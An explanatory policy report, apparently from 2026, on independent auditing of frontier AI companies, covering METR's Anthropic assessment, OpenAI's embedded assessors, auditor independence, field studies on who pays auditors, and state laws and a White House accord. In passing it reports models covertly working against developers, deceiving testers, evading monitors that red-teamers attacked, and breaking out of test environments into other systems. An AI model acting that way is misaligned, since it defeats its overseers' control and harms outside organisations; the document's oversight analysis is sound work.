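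They couldn't judge the 80% guess because they couldn't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the possible causes. They also couldn't check METR's finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottlenecks would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Someone who expects Anthropic to run short of computing power, for example, can't find out why METR was less worried about that.

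Even the AECI evidence depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that ability jumped once and then improved at the old rate. The internal models' scores make that hard to believe, but outsiders cannot check them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch in October that repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR had deep access, but its readers did not get a test they could repeat.

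Redaction had been less of a problem earlier in 2026, when METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the control of the companies using them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference. Evidence about the pace of research teaches a competitor how to train a better model, while evidence that an agent might misbehave is embarrassing but doesn't help competitors in that way.

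There are options between publishing everything and keeping it secret. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evidence about AI risk should be public in the first place.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's promise on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month the company published seven principles for outside assessors. One of them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports, was that it should have time to fix what they found before they published it. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

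| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success; possibly also its monitoring of AI agents | Its findings, after redaction |
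| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some lessons; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to ask all of the evaluators to remove confidential information and to delay their reports. A delay can be reasonable, because a report on a flaw in a monitoring system might help someone exploit it. Computer security researchers usually give software makers time to fix a bug for the same reason. But a delay also means customers keep using a product without knowing about the flaw.

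The details differ between the four. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings.

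Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a manager ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only insiders can supply.

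Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They can also ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

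The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers while every released model behaved well, its public report could cover only the released ones. METR's report on Anthropic, despite its redactions, did use scores from unreleased models. However, Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will have the full evidence. Transluce describes the committee as independent and can take disputes to it.

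METR's agreement is narrower but gives it more freedom. It covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR can set its own priorities, sample from copies of the model saved at different stages, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Such work may well make models safer without checking any public claim.

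Many AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had promised "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't met the pledge, but he welcomes its choice of assessors and the fact that it acted without being forced to. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a weaker promise, the White House accord on outside evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's.

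The agreements may be a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. That next version can be judged against *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, which recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. The current pilots last six weeks and four months, so they aren't continuous. Transluce has a route for escalation, and together the assessors cover two of the three areas where GovAI wants companies to start, the alignment of models (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and the monitoring of AI agents. They don't cover the third, which is what agents have permission to do inside the company.

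### Secrets in more hands

A company's secrets can be stolen from the evaluators who learn them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used it to run up a substantial bill for METR. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information. It still called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

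A company that invites several evaluators adds up their risks. If each of five evaluators had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

The 2% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a company might limit what it shares even with evaluators it trusts. The information Anthropic showed METR, including records of how it trains its models, would be valuable to a rival company or a foreign government.

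Working on site partly addresses this. GovAI argues that embedded evaluators can get deeper access under stronger security controls, because the data needn't leave the company. OpenAI requires a secure environment on its premises, and Anthropic supplies METR's equipment. But evaluators who use a company's computers may find it harder to keep their tests confidential from the company. Northeastern University's auditors kept their tests confidential from pymetrics while using a computer it supplied, but pymetrics was a much smaller business with less to protect.

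### Is METR independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered "No" and called the comparison deeply misleading. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority. METR, in Gyges's view, is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only for as long as Anthropic allows.

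METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges also traces financial links. METR accepts tokens, which could be worth millions of dollars. It grew out of an organisation that had received funding from what is now Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has since received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that the money went through RAND to disguise its source, but admits having no proof.

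METR's practice is the best answer to the criticism that evaluators are too close to the companies they evaluate. In May 2026, it published a review of an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR wrote that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also reviewed the new text when Anthropic prepared to revise the report, but it published both reviews and told readers to start with the one about the original.

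METR has been critical in other ways. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably have overlooked the missing survey answer and kept quiet about the job offer.

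But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Although METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its wording in November, it agreed both times that the risk was low. It hasn't yet had to tell the public that a model is dangerous when Anthropic says it is safe, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

Gyges's point about size holds for some tasks but not others. METR has about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff, and it has now taken on OpenAI as well. It couldn't monitor everything that thousands of Anthropic employees do. But checking a narrow claim takes far fewer people, and METR's small team was enough to find the gap between the public and private versions of the August report.

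Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and Anthropic has already dropped one check that METR wanted to make. But METR has less to lose than most auditors would. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it sometimes tests released models without the developer's involvement, including those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. If Anthropic shut it out, METR would lose access to the company's internal work but could still support itself. It could also tell the public what had happened, which would do some damage to Anthropic's credibility but wouldn't restore METR's access.

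METR has claimed less for itself than Amodei's comparison suggests. In an older statement, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

In September Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consultancy with far more staff than METR. Each company expects to invest $1 billion or more in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The partnership avoids the problem of size but raises the question of money more sharply. METR can refuse fees because donors support it, but a consultancy has to charge somebody. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

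## Does it matter who pays the auditor? Two field studies outside AI

Anthropic's preference for pooled or government money reflects the old worry that auditors go easy on whoever pays them. The audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how much this matters in AI audits. The nearest causal evidence comes from factories and restaurants. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed how pollution auditors were assigned work and paid. In Los Angeles County, restaurants had to post hygiene grades in their windows, and researchers still disagree about whether fewer people fell ill.

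### Why the fee might matter

An auditor who reports bad news can lose the client, because the company can hire someone else next year. Suppose a false clean report keeps a client worth $V$ in future fees, the chance that someone catches the lie is $q$, and getting caught costs the auditor $L$. The false report then pays whenever

$$V > qL$$

Suppose a client is worth $50,000 to the auditor ($V$) and getting caught lying would cost the auditor $500,000 ($L$). If the chance of getting caught ($q$) is 1%, the expected penalty is $5,000, so the auditor gains by lying. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty rises to $100,000, which is more than the client is worth. A reformer can therefore encourage honesty by raising $q$ or $L$, or by lowering $V$ by taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

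Few auditors would make this calculation consciously, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor's bias towards a client can be unconscious. Finance offers some evidence of bias towards clients. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is only a correlation, so Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment.

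### Factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

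Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the audits too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them, so $q$ was close to zero.

The trial covered all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit these audits. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

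| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the colleges' |

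Teams from the colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the trial, they also took measurements at some plants still under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the usual audits were.

At those plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, were over the legal limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit. The auditors also put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. An invented reading in that range makes a plant appear to comply with the law without looking suspiciously low.

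Across all pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limit and the auditors reported about 84.5%. The share of "clean" readings that were really over the limit was therefore at least

$$\frac{84.5 - 55.7}{84.5} \approx 34\%$$

Under the old rules, about a third of the readings that reported compliance were false. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, from 29% of all readings to about 5%. If plants actually complied as often as before, about 9% of the readings that reported compliance would then be false.

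The new rules changed how individual firms reported, so their effect didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new rules.

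Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, so an honest audit posed little risk to plants slightly over the limit. The average also depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the reduction.

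The changes came as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect. But the jump is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because accuracy pay began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if the money came from a central fund but plants still chose their auditors, they could keep choosing lenient ones. Higher pay without checks would make false reports more profitable.

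### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Inspectors had long checked hygiene at restaurants in Los Angeles County, but customers rarely learned the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade. A score of 90 or more earned an A. During 1998, most cities in the county began requiring restaurants to display the card, though on different dates. Before its city's requirement took effect, a restaurant could choose whether to display the card.

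*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this change to study disclosure. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%. To check whether restaurants had really become cleaner, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness from 1995 to 1999. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect. They concluded that compulsory cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

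This became one of the best-known results in favour of disclosure, and officials elsewhere cited it when they introduced their own grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded that the grades probably hadn't caused the drop. They collected hospital data going back to 1983 and found that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the period Jin and Leslie studied. A single egg ranch appeared to be the main source. Illness was already falling when grading began, and it also fell in places without new grades. In 1998, reported salmonella infections fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

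There was also a problem with the statistical model. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, which had the same outbreak, gives these changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions after January 1998. (A change of −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.)

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

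The effect of the grades is the first difference minus the second, and it is close to zero. But Jin and Leslie's model let food-borne illness and other disorders follow separate trends in Los Angeles while assuming they followed the same trend everywhere else. In this comparison, that replaces both −0.19 and +0.09 in the middle column with their average, −0.05. Food-borne illness in Los Angeles then seems to have fallen by an extra 0.15 and other disorders to have risen by an extra 0.14, which makes the grades look very effective. When Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced the cards, it produced a similar "effect" there.

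Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, accepted that the model should have allowed separate trends. They still found a large drop in Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California, but no significant drop compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of the Los Angeles grades might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers 55,000 square miles, and that benefits spreading from Los Angeles should have appeared there first and only gradually elsewhere. The drop appeared across the whole region at once, in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most restaurants. The outbreak seems to explain the drop much better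 than the grade cards do.

A later trial is also evidence against a large health benefit. When King County, which includes Seattle, introduced hygiene ratings in 2017, researchers divided the county into four areas and chose at random which would start first. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or the way restaurants handled food. The ratings may have encouraged more customers to report food poisoning.

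Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on revenue or inspection scores, so none of this overturns the finding that customers responded to the cards, though it is easier to change where people eat than to make kitchens safer.

The grades also came from government inspectors rather than the restaurants, so the Los Angeles cards combined disclosure with an independent check. New York City's hiring law includes only part of this combination, since employers must post audit results but can choose and pay the auditor. NIST's face recognition results are closer to restaurant grades, but IntelliVision didn't have to display its results alongside its claim of "zero bias".

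Even these inspectors were sometimes lenient. Before the cards, scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The inspectors' pay didn't depend on the restaurant, so they may have done this out of sympathy. In King County, too, inspectors seem to have become less likely to record serious violations for the same practices. Having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor therefore won't remove every reason to be lenient, particularly where one point decides whether the company passes.

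### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that auditors can lie on a large scale when their clients choose them and nobody checks, and that the same auditors can become much more honest under different rules. It is weaker evidence about how to get honest audits of AI.

A second laboratory can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect a similar result. Impact ratios for hiring software come fairly close to this, because another auditor can repeat the calculation from the same records. Many other ethics claims have no agreed measure. For example, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up depended heavily on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. If a second team got a different figure, nobody could tell whether METR had been biased or the two teams had just made different assumptions, so neither team could fairly be paid for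 accuracy.

The trial also specified what the auditors had to measure. AI companies often help decide this, as HireVue did in ORCAA's audit, and they might still do so if an independent party paid the auditor.

Auditors can depend on a company for access as well as money. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity, whereas a frontier AI company can usually stop cooperating. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need access to the next model may soften their criticism to keep it. METR refuses fees, but future access to Anthropic is still part of its $V$. Redaction makes this worse because it hides the evidence others would need to catch a mistake, which lowers $q$. But METR probably has far more to lose from a damaged reputation than an obscure audit firm in Gujarat does, so its $L$ is higher. Duflo and colleagues think reputation can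 work better where there are few auditors, but note that it hasn't reliably kept American financial auditors honest.

For an honest audit to change a company's behavior, someone also has to act on the report. The worst polluters in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator already regularly punished them. New York City's hiring law has no pass mark and little enforcement. More truthful audits under that law would tell applicants more about the software, but would give employers with bad results little new reason to replace it.

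### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to letting companies pay their own auditors, but recommend research rather than any one of them because the evidence is limited. In January 2026 they wanted progress by the end of the year. They also want rules that apply whoever pays, such as limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and a waiting period when staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which could all gain from more auditing.

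Companies could pay for audits through a shared fund. If companies with combined annual revenue of $50 billion paid in 0.1% of it, the fund would have $50 million a year, enough for 200 auditors at $250,000 each. That would be a large addition to a field that, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, has only a few hundred full-time staff. But the companies would have to agree on the terms, or a government would have to impose them, and either could take years. Someone must also decide who gets the money. If each company can still pick its auditor from an approved list, the auditors have a reason to please it.

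A regulator or other third party could assign the auditors instead. This part of the Gujarat reform most directly prevents companies from choosing lenient auditors, but in frontier AI a random draw could send an auditor with the wrong expertise. Apollo Research, with perhaps 15 to 20 people, specialises in deceptive models, and other groups specialise in biological risks. The regulator could draw only from groups with the right skills, but there might be just two or three of them. New auditors also need time to learn how a company works and to pass its security checks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about a client, which would save time but also let the two sides grow friendly.

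Insurers could also pay the auditor, and would want accurate answers about any harm that might lead to a claim. They could act faster than a government, since a company that wants cover has a reason to give the auditor access. However, insurers have little past loss data for judging the risks of frontier AI, and would have to hire from the same small pool of experts.

Public funding would make auditors fully independent of the industry. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows that a state can build expertise. But governments usually hire slowly and can't easily match the salaries at AI companies, and a change of government can alter what the auditors look for. If a budget takes a year to approve, the model that prompted it may be out of use before the audit starts.

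Large customers such as banks and hospitals could also pay for audits of the systems they use. They want accurate audits, but each would prefer that another customer pay. An audit for a bank also may not cover what a hospital needs to know.

A randomised trial could compare some of these options, but there are too few frontier AI companies to run one with them. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose which three get new payment rules. Even if those three all got harsher audits than the other three, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. Hiring software is a better place to start, because researchers found 116 audits posted under New York City's law and a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios. The city could assign and pay auditors for a random half of the employers and repeat a fifth of the calculations. It would first have to stop employers from avoiding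 a strict auditor by deciding that the law doesn't cover them.

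## Laws and pledges that call for outside auditors

Auditors in Gujarat became more honest after someone other than the plant they audited chose and paid them. No American rule requires that arrangement for frontier AI companies. But in July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that requires yearly outside audits of these companies from 2028, and in September six companies promised President Trump that they would bring in outside auditors voluntarily.

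### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and chief executives Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, aren't among the six.

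Each company committed itself to four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length. The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | Dates |
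|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
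| An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | The company "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Mascellino connects the concern about break-ins to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

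The accord creates no legal duties, and its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was just "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

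If a company that signed the accord falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could still treat the statement as deceptive advertising. But the FTC would need a specific false statement, and the accord is loose enough that companies can comply without making one.

The accord's dates make it easier to check than the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. In January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. Oddly, though, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor who starts in early January may have little to test against. The board committees that meet by the end of that month will probably have to rely on the companies' own staff.

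### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire specialists for six months, let them attack the systems that monitor its models, and publish their report. Another could hire the consultancy that designed its controls, have it read policy documents for two weeks, and keep the report private. Both could say that they had kept the promise. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, also criticizes these omissions. The former telecoms regulator Tom Wheeler objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

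This also puts careful auditors at a disadvantage. If a thorough assessment costs $1 million and a superficial one costs $200,000, and either satisfies the accord, a company has little reason to pay for the thorough one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor's commentary on Federal News Network, asks for rules partly because they would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Plants in Gujarat had likewise paid less than a proper audit cost.

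Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a company builds a monitor meant to catch one in ten of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and it does, the auditor could find that the control is working as intended even though it misses the other nine. In December the White House described the auditor's job differently, saying it was to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This description is even vaguer, though it sounds more useful, and an auditor could reasonably ask which of the two jobs the company is hiring it to do.

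The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish anything, although it says its four layers together will give the public confidence. The auditor reports to the board committee. OpenAI has presented its agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling the accord, and those agreements do allow some published reports.

The public knows even less about the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier AI systems, which an executive order of 2 June led to. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Government reviewers may be more independent than a hired auditor, but if the rules for their reviews are secret, outsiders can't tell what a successful review means.

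### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) settles several questions the accord leaves open. It covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that develop models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the harm must also occur in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

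From 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. Each year it must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the act and its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain every deviation and recommend improvements.

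For example, a company's framework might promise to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and to hold back any model that scores above 20 on a test of the company's choosing. If the company releases a model that scored 25, the auditor has to report it. It is less clear whether the auditor can object that 20 is too lenient. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the auditor examines the model's risks and the measures against them. The company could also raise the limit to 30. It would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the next audit would use the new limit.

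The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee. Crowell & Moring reports that neither may have a financial interest in the other. This probably refers to holdings such as shares, since no company could hire an auditor if the rule also covered the fee. New York City's hiring law has a similar rule. In both cases, an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

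The company must publish the report in some form within 30 days of receiving it, but the law firms describe that form differently. Levi and colleagues say the public gets a redacted copy with a summary, while Crowell & Moring mentions only a "high-level summary". The difference matters because METR's redacted report on Anthropic let readers see which conclusions depended on missing evidence, and a summary written by the company could leave that out. The report also goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, so officials can learn of a violation without waiting for a complaint, whereas New York City's officials mostly had to wait for one.

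Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.015% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. A thorough audit of a frontier company might well cost more than $1 million, so a company that didn't mind the lawsuit and the publicity could save money by skipping its first audit.

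The computing threshold may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that took $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would take $10^{26}$ in 2028, when the audits start. It would be just as dangerous but no longer over the threshold.

### California and New York rely on publication

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came before the Illinois law and share much of its wording, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a common template. But in California and New York, companies describe their own safety work and no outsider has to confirm it. Illinois added what Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls "independent verification".

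| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million; model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | The same, but the model's computing must also have cost more than $100 million | The same as California |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Who chooses the auditor | No auditor | No auditor | The company |
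| What the public sees | Safety framework and reports on new models | Safety framework and reports on new models | The same, plus a redacted audit report or summary |
| Time to report a serious incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

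The two publication laws are still an improvement on voluntary disclosure. They require companies to publish something about their safety tests, so readers no longer have to guess what a company's silence means. In California and Illinois, the report on a new model must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, or that none did. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without an auditor, though, an employee will usually have to be the one who notices and reports a false statement. All three laws protect or encourage such reports to some degree.

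None of the three laws would require an auditor to check most of the ethics claims that AI companies make. An auditor in Illinois has no duty to examine whether a chatbot is safe for children, whether hiring software is fair or whether an image generator learned only from licensed pictures, because failures in these areas are unlikely to kill 50 people in one incident. A company that passes the Illinois audit could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had checked its safety practices, and a parent might easily assume that the audit covered the chatbot's advice on dieting.

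### Laws about the auditors themselves

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three further measures that concern auditors rather than AI companies. None requires a developer to hire an auditor, sets the auditor's fee or makes anyone publish a report.

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check a developer's safety measures and compliance with the law. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or carry out AI audits. The public will be able to see who is on the register, but it will only begin to work like accreditation if auditors have to show competence and independence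 to join, rather than just fill in a form.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license outside auditors and to recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Licensing could let the state remove a bad auditor from the market, which Illinois's law doesn't seem to allow.

The Transparency Coalition advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the two Californian ones, so it isn't a neutral observer. It expects auditors to be careful because their reputation is at stake, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk of ruin wasn't enough to make Andersen honest, which is a good argument for having standards and a register as well.

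### Europe's two kinds of audit

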